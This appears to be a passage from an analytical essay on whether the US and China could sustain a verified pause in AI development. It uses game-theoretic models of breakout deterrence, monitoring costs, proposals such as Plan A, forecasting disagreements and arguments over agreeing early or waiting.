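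Some rules that a leader might adopt alone would increase the danger. One such rule would let researchers use only older models to build new ones, much like the waiting period that Amodei wants. In the simulation, it cuts the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 68% if the follower is ignored, but raises the total risk from 80% to 87% when the follower is racing. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up.

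### The price of deterring a breakout

A joint pause keeps the gap fixed as long as neither country breaks out. In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If inspectors find a breakout within the response window, the other country can restart its own programme, and the two race. The payoffs before the cost of monitoring are:

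| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and gets away with it (T) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

Gan gets these numbers by valuing survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, with control shared equally unless one country breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race.

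A country that breaks out gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. Its expected gain is zero when the chance of being caught is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter breakouts even if it would miss most of them, because the loss from being caught is about twice the gain from success.

To work out how much monitoring that takes, let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a continuing breakout. The chance that it goes undiscovered for a window of w months is e^(−mw). For this to be no more than 68%, mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), which is 0.383. If the window is twelve months, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors can take at most 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

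This would probably not satisfy a defence ministry. A government that calculates as the model assumes would not try a breakout, but a desperate one, or one that underestimated the inspectors, would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and neither country would agree to pay for it.

How much monitoring the countries will accept depends on how much they gain from the pause. Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Deterring a breakout requires m to be at least 0.383/w, where w is the number of months the countries have to respond. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months. If the countries have less time, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would reduce their payoffs by more than the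 pause adds.

### Why the time runs out

During the pause, both countries keep building data centres to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, this doubles the speed of research once a year. A follower that breaks out later in the pause therefore closes the same gap in less time:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
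|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the pause would be worth 0.70 to each country, compared with 1.0 for a race.

Neither government would see this happening if it watched only the other's AI models, because the gap between the two sides' models would be the same as on the first day. Each would also have to count the other's chips. Inspectors would have to get faster during the pause, too. If they need ten months to find a breakout, they are quick enough at the start, but a follower that breaks out at month 12 will have overtaken the leader before they find it. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

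### What lengthens or shortens a pause

The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
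| The follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and uses no diffusion | Never |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the countries can afford more of it. If monitoring costs half as much, they need a window of only 3.45 months, and the pause holds until month 31.8. By then, only about four months of the planned three years remain, and the leader will restart before a breakout could succeed.

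Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe after a three-year joint pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game. This raises the payoff from a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so the countries have less to gain from a breakout and can spend more on preventing one. They then need a window of only 5.44 months. They would also have to verify the safety research, but matched research is still worthwhile if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

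The last two rows of the table matter most for the United States and China. A follower that relies on the leader's discoveries slows down when the leader stops, but one that relies on its own research does not. A follower six months behind with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. As China makes more of its own chips and depends less on American models, an agreement therefore gets harder to sustain, even if the gap between the two countries stays the same.

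The American lead may also be smaller than Gan assumes. By the public measures described earlier, China's best model was about three months behind in December 2026. If Chinese developers get 80% of their progress from diffusion, the catch-up formula implies they would take about six months to catch up with a leader that stopped. That is less than the required 6.89 months, so with these payoffs a pause could not begin unless monitoring were cheaper or unreleased models gave American companies a longer lead.

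Better security could also give the leader more time. If American companies halved the rate at which their discoveries reach the follower, and the follower's own research stayed the same, catch-up time at the start would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly the aim of chip controls, would raise it to 13.3 months.

If the rivals are exactly level, even a tiny breakout puts the side that cheats ahead, so how long a pause can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months' full-speed progress is enough, no pause is possible at Gan's monitoring cost. If it takes twelve months' progress, the pause can last until month 12.4, and if it takes eighteen, until month 22.8.

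### Why missiles allowed more time

The United States asked similar questions before it joined START, the treaty with Moscow that cut long-range nuclear weapons. A 1989 US government paper cited by Gan listed three separate tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Before the Senate voted on the treaty, its Intelligence Committee received answers to more than a hundred formal questions, and committee staff visited American monitoring operations. Boren (1992), in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty*, told the Senate that the committee had reviewed American technical means of monitoring, such as satellites, and the treaty's provisions for sharing data from missile tests.

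Missiles made the task easier in two ways. First, a country that already faced thousands of warheads would have needed a large secret build-up to gain much, and that would have taken years. If the window had been three years, Gan's formula would have required only one finding every eight years on average, at about a fifth of the most the countries would pay. Second, the window did not shrink as the treaty aged, because START limited the missiles and bombers themselves. The AI pause in the model stops development but lets both sides keep stockpiling the chips needed for a breakout.

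According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, START and its successor, New START, together held for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and New START expired in 2026. The dispute over Ukraine ended inspections while each side still had a long time to respond to a breakout. An unrelated dispute could also end an AI agreement before the window for responding to a breakout became too short.

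### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan presents 18.9 months as the result of chosen inputs, not as a forecast, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 is just as arbitrary. It includes only resources, not the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main obstacle to arms control.

The results depend especially on the assumed risks. A race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe in the game and an 80% risk in the simulation. If the game uses the simulation's risks, a leader that discovers a breakout at the start of the pause would rather let its rival go ahead than restart and make catastrophe more likely. The follower would know this and have no reason to fear being caught. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart eventually becomes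 believable. Both would keep the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fear of AI therefore gives governments a reason to pause, but it can also weaken the threat that protects the pause.

Lower risks don't solve the problem. If a full-speed takeoff by the leader alone carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat would be believable from the start. But avoiding a race would then be worth so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring after about three days.

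The leader can also break out of the pause. Gan derives the follower's catch-up time from the model but assumes the follower needs twelve months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that response time also shrinks as computing power grows, and twelve months of progress is enough for the leader to win, the pause lasts only until month 12.4.

In the game, a breakout is also decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, however, a follower that breaks out at the start still loses the race, even if the leader waits the scheduled three years to restart. The leader is the first to surpass human scientists, in month 39.6, because at equal capability the follower's research is only about 13% as fast. This follower therefore has little reason to break out unless a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it allows an attack. If only finishing first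 matters, the main example makes a pause look more fragile than it is.

Monitoring makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even after both countries have accepted inspectors and paid for them, racing is still an equilibrium, as it is in any assurance game. The game also leaves out false alarms from inspectors, which in practice could end an agreement that neither side had broken.

The general argument holds despite most of this. If computing power grows while capability stays fixed, a breakout gets faster, whatever the payoffs are. Doubling the full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 36 moves the closing date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

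### Would Plan A pass the test?

The most detailed proposal for such a pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The group calls it Plan A because they recommend it, though they don't predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under joint limits until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, and then pause development until 2040.

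According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The planners think this would account for 98.5% of all chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

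Plan A would also require developers to publish nearly everything they do in their research data centres in real time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a company audited monthly could cheat for a month between visits, but rivals reading live logs could notice almost at once. The project estimates that the equipment for checking data centres would initially cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme in the paper needs special hardware in every data centre and a shared facility that both sides trust to run private computations. If monitoring is this cheap, the cost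 in Gan's example may be far too high.

A five-year pause is much longer than 18.9 months, or even 31.8. But Plan A also slows the growth of computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from an AI research group, quotes the plan's own figures, which work out at growth of between 1.3 and 2 times a year from 2034 to 2040. Gan assumes four times a year. China would also have nearly caught up by then, so the formula for equal rivals fits best. If twelve months of full-speed progress is a decisive lead, it gives the following results:

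| Yearly growth in computing power | Last month at Gan's monitoring cost | Last month at half that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 | 26 |
| 2 times | 22 | 48 |
| 1.6 times | 32 | The whole five years |
| 1.3 times | The whole five years | The whole five years |

On these figures Plan A could pass if computing power grew slowly enough or monitoring was cheap. However, the table assumes that when the pause begins, a breakout would need twelve months to become decisive, which is generous for 2035. Computing power would already have grown about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a country was a year from superintelligence in 2029, it might be only a month away by 2033. With a one-month window, monitoring would have to cost about a seventh of what Gan assumes.

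Forethought argues that a growing stock of chips would make a later takeoff faster. It uses the planners' estimate that ten times more computing power makes a takeoff about five times faster, and calculates that a takeoff would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could be over in a day by 2040. Live logs might reveal it in time, but two governments would struggle to agree on a response before it ended.

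The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy what the other had built since signing, and any race would resume at roughly its old speed.

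Like the threat to restart in Gan's game, this threat deters only if the victim would carry it out. Forethought doubts that the victim would. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. To stop either side from quickly rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The cheating country might already have copied its best model elsewhere, and if the victim hesitated for even a few days, it could be too late.

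Forethought leans towards freezing the hardware instead. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time changes only because computing power grows, so a pause that froze the number of chips as well as capability would keep that time at about twelve months throughout. The drawback is that larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that rely on cleverer, less transparent methods. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is unsure which route is safer but would begin with frozen hardware, because governments could allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

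## What do the parties have to foresee, and how good are the forecasts?

Gan's pause lasts 18.9 months if computing power doubles every six months, but only 10.9 if it doubles every three. Governments would have to settle on such a figure before they signed, when nobody could be sure of it. Six quantities matter most in the models of cooperation:

| Quantity | A party that guesses too low | A party that guesses too high |
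|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Races, which makes cautious rivals race too | Gives up benefits for little extra safety |
| Speed of safety progress | Thinks pacing would cost too much, and refuses | Agrees to a pace that safety work can't match |
| Size of its own lead | Cuts safety that it could have afforded to keep | Pauses alone for too long and is overtaken |
| Decisiveness | Accepts slow inspections, and a small breakout wins the race | Refuses any deal that a small breakout could escape |
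| Growth of computing power | Expects a pause to last longer than it can | Ends a pause too early, or never starts one |
| Rival's willingness to hold back | Races against a rival that would have cooperated | Holds back alone |

Small forecasting errors can be enough to prevent cooperation. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms prefer pacing to racing once the hazard exceeds 4% a year. If both estimate it at 3% when it is actually 5%, they will race even though both would be better off pacing.

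The parties can estimate some of these quantities much better than others. They can estimate computing power fairly well from chip sales and satellite pictures, and the lead roughly from public tests. No test measures the hazard, and there are no past cases to count because AI has never caused a disaster on the scale that these models assume. Most published forecasts predict when AI will reach some level of ability. They help estimate how much time is left to reach an agreement, but not how dangerous it would be to go without one.

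### Failures that nobody expects

Developers can't coordinate to prevent a failure they haven't thought of. Stefan Torges examines this problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, using the example of AI systems that bargain with each other.

Suppose two developers' systems negotiate over territory, and one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other uses a different standard of fairness, it may refuse, and a war may follow that leaves both sides worse off. This could happen even if each system does what its developer wants. Torges compares this to the Cuban missile crisis, in which both governments wanted to avoid nuclear war but came close to one.

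Systems that developers train separately are more likely to clash in this way. People from different cultures also differ in what they think is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which Western students' average offers were usually between 42% and 48%, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

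Developers who saw the problem coming could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. An agreement on compatible training would largely enforce itself, because a developer that broke it would put its own system at risk of conflict. Without that awareness, Torges sees three ways in which developers might still avoid the failure:

- **Trial and error.** Early systems interact badly, and each developer adjusts its own until they get along. This needs several rounds of failures that everyone survives.
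- **Similar systems.** Developers may use similar methods, or all buy the same bargaining software because it works best. However, even identical training methods can produce incompatible systems, because training starts from random numbers.
- **A joint project for other reasons.** Developers might merge their work to share costs or expertise, as European countries did to build the CERN physics laboratory.

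Trial and error had some effect in 2026, when the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. Torges suggests producing such lessons on purpose, through tournaments in which different developers' systems interact before release. Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment. But later developers would then have to adapt to whichever system came first, which would give everyone another reason to hurry.

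### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting contests). Respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

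The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a slightly earlier date, 2047.

The panel's short-term forecasts already looked too slow before the survey closed. The experts forecast the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's other dates are also too late, though it doesn't prove that 2050 is, because the definition of AGI covers far more than software.

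OpenAI has a much earlier date for a narrower achievement. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would advance AI research under human supervision, rather than outperform professionals in every office job. The date is also a target, which a company may set partly to motivate its staff. However, OpenAI says it met its previous target, an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

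A government that believed the panel's median forecast might see no need to negotiate soon. But in December 2026, a government that expected automated researchers in March 2028 would have had fifteen months left to negotiate, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years, with interruptions, to negotiate START.

People inside AI companies also expect much faster progress than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, give the first and third rows below, and the Korean summary gives the others:

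| Expectation for 2030 | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work | 5% | More than half |
| Median growth of the US economy implied by the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The second and third rows include only adults who have jobs. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to work there. The survey can't separate these explanations. Either way, a company that asks for a limit on the speed of AI development has to persuade legislators whose voters mostly don't share its staff's expectations.

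### A sevenfold change of pace

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. He published them anyway because he thinks the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

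*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Such a change could wreck an agreement based on the old trend. Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If they set a limit 0.078 below the current loss, they would have three and a half years to improve their monitoring before they reached it at the old pace, but six months at the new pace.

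Whether the new pace will last depends on its cause. Before OpenAI released its data, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI was already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company had probably reached that rate. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls this extrapolation naive.

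gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the loss data. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that it already had. On this account the jump was largely a matter of catching up, and progress should slow again when the backlog runs out. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years' research. But AI could also have helped OpenAI to catch up, so both explanations may be partly right.

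The loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure. He adds that companies process text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI's test sample was small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

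Two broader measures of ability show no such break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies that limited loss alone could stay within the limit and still make their models more capable in the later stages of training.

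### Can better forecasters help?

AI systems have become good forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance (p = 0.935), whereas they had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

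de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and by August 2026 he thought they were close. He has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, but Wilson's figures support him.

This skill may not carry over to the questions that matter most for cooperation. Contest questions have answers within months, so forecasters get many chances to learn from their mistakes. They get no such practice at predicting whether the first superintelligence will escape control. A rival's plans are also secret, and a published forecast that it will race may push it to do so.

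Good short-term forecasts could still help with parts of the problem. Forecasters could estimate how many advanced chips Chinese factories will make by next June, which bears on the growth of computing power, or whether the next round of talks will take place on time, which bears on the rival's intentions. Both governments could see within months how accurate these forecasts had been.

### Rehearsing the race

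Scenario exercises can reveal problems that nobody had considered, which Torges thinks is what developers most need. They don't show how likely a future is. At the 2019 meeting that Duettmann and colleagues recorded, a session on forecasts of AI progress recommended scenario planning, including a search for "no regrets" scenarios. A no-regrets step is worth taking whichever forecast turns out to be right.

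In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, teams represent governments and leading AI companies. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, negotiate with each other, and face consequences described by facilitators. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change a game dramatically.

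These patterns resemble what the models predict, but the game's designers decided how its technology would develop, and the facilitators judged games they had run themselves. The results are better evidence of how people negotiate under pressure than of what AI will do. A player who has watched an agreement collapse may also think of a weakness that a treaty's drafters would otherwise miss.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario with dates, so readers can check it against events. In it, AI doubles the speed of a fictional American company's algorithmic progress by late 2026. The company has a superhuman AI coder in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year.

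Progress was slower at first than the scenario predicted. When AI Futures graded its predictions for 2025, the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AGI to a later date, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again. If Cotra is right about Anthropic, by November 2026 AI was speeding up research roughly as much as the scenario had predicted. This comparison is loose because Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, while the scenario's figure covers only algorithmic progress.

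The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate. In it, China starts to bring its AI research under national control in mid-2026, whereas Rendall and colleagues found little sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. The American company in the scenario faces its main decision about slowing down in October 2027, after a leak to the press, but Amodei publicly called for a slower pace thirteen months before that date. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that rivals' choices may be harder to foresee than the technology, even for people who follow both closely.

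### Seeing the same evidence and still disagreeing

Sharing information doesn't always settle a disagreement about risk. Suppose countries A and B are considering a joint pause that would make each lose benefits worth 10. If AI is dangerous, a race will end in a disaster in which each loses 50, and the pause would prevent it. So a country should accept the pause if it thinks the chance that AI is dangerous is above 20%.

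A starts with an estimate of 50% and B with 2%. They share all their test results and agree that a dangerous AI is five times as likely to fail a certain safety test as a harmless one. Each failure then multiplies both countries' odds of danger by five:

| Shared evidence | A's estimate | B's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 50% | 2% | B refuses |
| One failed test | 83% | 9% | B refuses |
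| Two failed tests | 96% | 34% | Both accept |

After one failure, A is almost sure of the danger and B still prefers to race, although neither is hiding anything or reasoning badly. They disagree because they started with different estimates, known as priors. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must agree if their current estimates are common knowledge. The proof doesn't apply to people with different priors, and Torges notes that many priors are reasonable and that no rule determines which one is right.

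The countries might also disagree about what a failed test means. If B thinks a dangerous AI is only 1.2 times as likely to fail as a safe one, persuading B will take 14 failures instead of two. Real experts have this problem too. METR (2025) surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about how AI might speed up its own development, partly because people disagreed so much about what existing measurements implied.

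A could instead pay B, in trade or technology, to accept the pause. After one failed test, A expects to gain about 32 from the pause and B expects to lose about 5, so a payment of 6 would leave both better off by their own estimates. But B would then have a reason to pretend to be less worried than it was, and inspectors can't verify how dangerous a government thinks AI is the way they can verify how many chips it has.

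## Should rivals agree early or wait for evidence?

Two countries that would interpret the same test results differently may find it easier to agree before the results arrive. They would know less about the danger, but they would also know less about which of them will win, and uncertainty about winning gives each a reason to accept fair terms.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Oran Young, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, argued in 1989 that governments behind a "veil of uncertainty", unable to tell how a rule will affect them, tend to prefer rules they could accept wherever they ended up. Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that as competing projects near completion, it becomes clearer who is ahead, and the leader has less selfish reason to share the benefits.

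Suppose the winner of a race gets a prize worth 100, but the race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both rivals with nothing. An agreement to go slowly cuts that chance to 10% and splits the prize evenly, so the agreement is worth an average of 45 to each rival.

| A party's chance of winning the race | What the race is worth to it | Does it accept the even split? |
|---|---|---|
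| 50% | 35 | Yes |
| 64% | 45 | It is indifferent |
| 80% | 56 | No |

A deal is still possible when one side's odds reach 80%, but the split has to be uneven. If the leader took 70% of the prize, it would expect 63 and the follower 27, and both would do better than if they raced. The follower would have to trust a much stronger rival to hand over the other 30%.

Uncertainty about who will win helps rivals agree only if they admit that they are uncertain. If each believes it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 45.5 from the race. Together they would demand at least 91 from an agreement worth 90, so no split could satisfy both.

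Signing early also doesn't ensure that a party will stay in the deal. A party whose odds rise to 80% after it signs an even split gains 11 by walking out, so it will stay only if the penalty for leaving is larger than that. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up any right to claim the Moon two years before either could land people on it, and the Americans kept to the treaty after they got there first. But owning the Moon was worth very little, whereas superintelligence might be worth a great deal.

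Bostrom also saw reasons not to start too early. Governments are unlikely to build a worldwide project around a technology that few of them take seriously, and a joint project could speed up development before anyone knew how to make the technology safe.

### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what will go wrong. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

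Negotiators could make the same kind of mistake in an early AI treaty by limiting only the computing power used for training. Developers could still make models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem.

Amodei argued against a pause in 2023 on the grounds that researchers could learn too little from the models of the time. This is a good argument about safety research, which needs something to study, but a weaker one against early cooperation in general. Governments could have used a pause to design inspections and trace chips, neither of which requires a dangerous model.

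The value of waiting depends on whether the parties will still be able to act when the evidence arrives. Take the pause described earlier, which costs each country 10 and prevents a loss of 50 if AI is dangerous. Suppose that a year's wait would settle whether AI is dangerous, but that a pause might by then have become impossible. If the chance of danger is 30% and the chance of losing the means to pause is w, waiting costs 0.3 × (10 + 40w) on average, and pausing now costs 10. Waiting is cheaper as long as w is below 58%. For other estimates of the danger, the limits are:

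| Chance that AI is dangerous | Waiting is better if the chance of losing the means to pause is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 6% |

People who think AI is probably dangerous therefore shouldn't wait unless they are nearly sure that a later pause would work. The example assumes that nothing goes wrong during the year and that the evidence convinces everyone, and both assumptions favour waiting.

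### How governments could lose the means to act

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, studied how a later pause could become impossible. *The Closing Window*, which he published in August 2026, starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let developers get around the ban. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would undermine it, including these:

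| Development | Why it makes restraint harder | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to small or secret sites | Nobody can rule out a hidden training run | With difficulty |
| More factories make advanced chips | New chips reach buyers whom nobody tracks | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | Each site stays below the size that inspectors watch | With difficulty |
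| Algorithms improve | The same model needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| The dangerous model's weights get out | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| The economy comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses resist limits | With difficulty |
| Governments refuse inspections | Rivals can't confirm each other's restraint | Yes |

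Better algorithms could close the window for an agreement even if no one broke a rule. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 100 in about six years at the slow end of that range, or in less than two years at the fast end. Governments could slow this progress by restricting research and interviewing researchers about their work, but the interviews would be of little use once AI systems did the research themselves.

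Once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to watch small groups of chips all over the world instead of a few large data centres. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which inspectors can find, but running it takes only a few. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, so even an honest developer couldn't prove that it had deleted everything.

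Barnett concludes that governments should act early because there are no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until a developer trains it. This uncertainty is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't establish when to act, and it would have supported a pause in 2023 as much as it does now.

Waiting also improves some of the conditions for an agreement. Inspection methods get better, and frightening incidents make leaders more willing to accept inspections. Barnett himself thinks leaders would probably refuse intrusive inspections today, but might accept them if they seemed the only way to avoid a catastrophic race. He likewise rates a refusal to allow inspections as reversible, but not the discovery of a better algorithm.

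He therefore recommends keeping the option of restraint open, rather than using it immediately. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and tell rivals where their large data centres are. In the 30% example, suppose that such measures cost 1 and cut the chance of losing the means to pause from 40% to 10%:

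- Pausing now costs 10.
- Waiting without preparing costs 7.8.
- Preparing and then waiting costs 5.2.

Barnett recommends export controls to keep chip-making equipment in few hands, so that new chips remain easy to trace. These controls could hinder cooperation, because they give China a reason to build its own equipment and to suspect that American talk of safety is a way of staying ahead.

### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

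Rivals that decide to agree early still have to settle the terms. In the repeated games described earlier, parties that care more about the future keep their promises more easily because they have more to lose from a breach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that those games start after the parties have chosen a deal. He added a bargaining phase and found that a long future makes it harder to reach one, because states that expect to live with the terms for decades have a reason to hold out for better ones.

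A simple version with invented numbers shows both effects. Racing is worth 0 a year to each side. Each of the two possible deals gives the side it favours 6 a year and the other side 4. Both sides hold out for the deal that favours them until one accepts the other deal.

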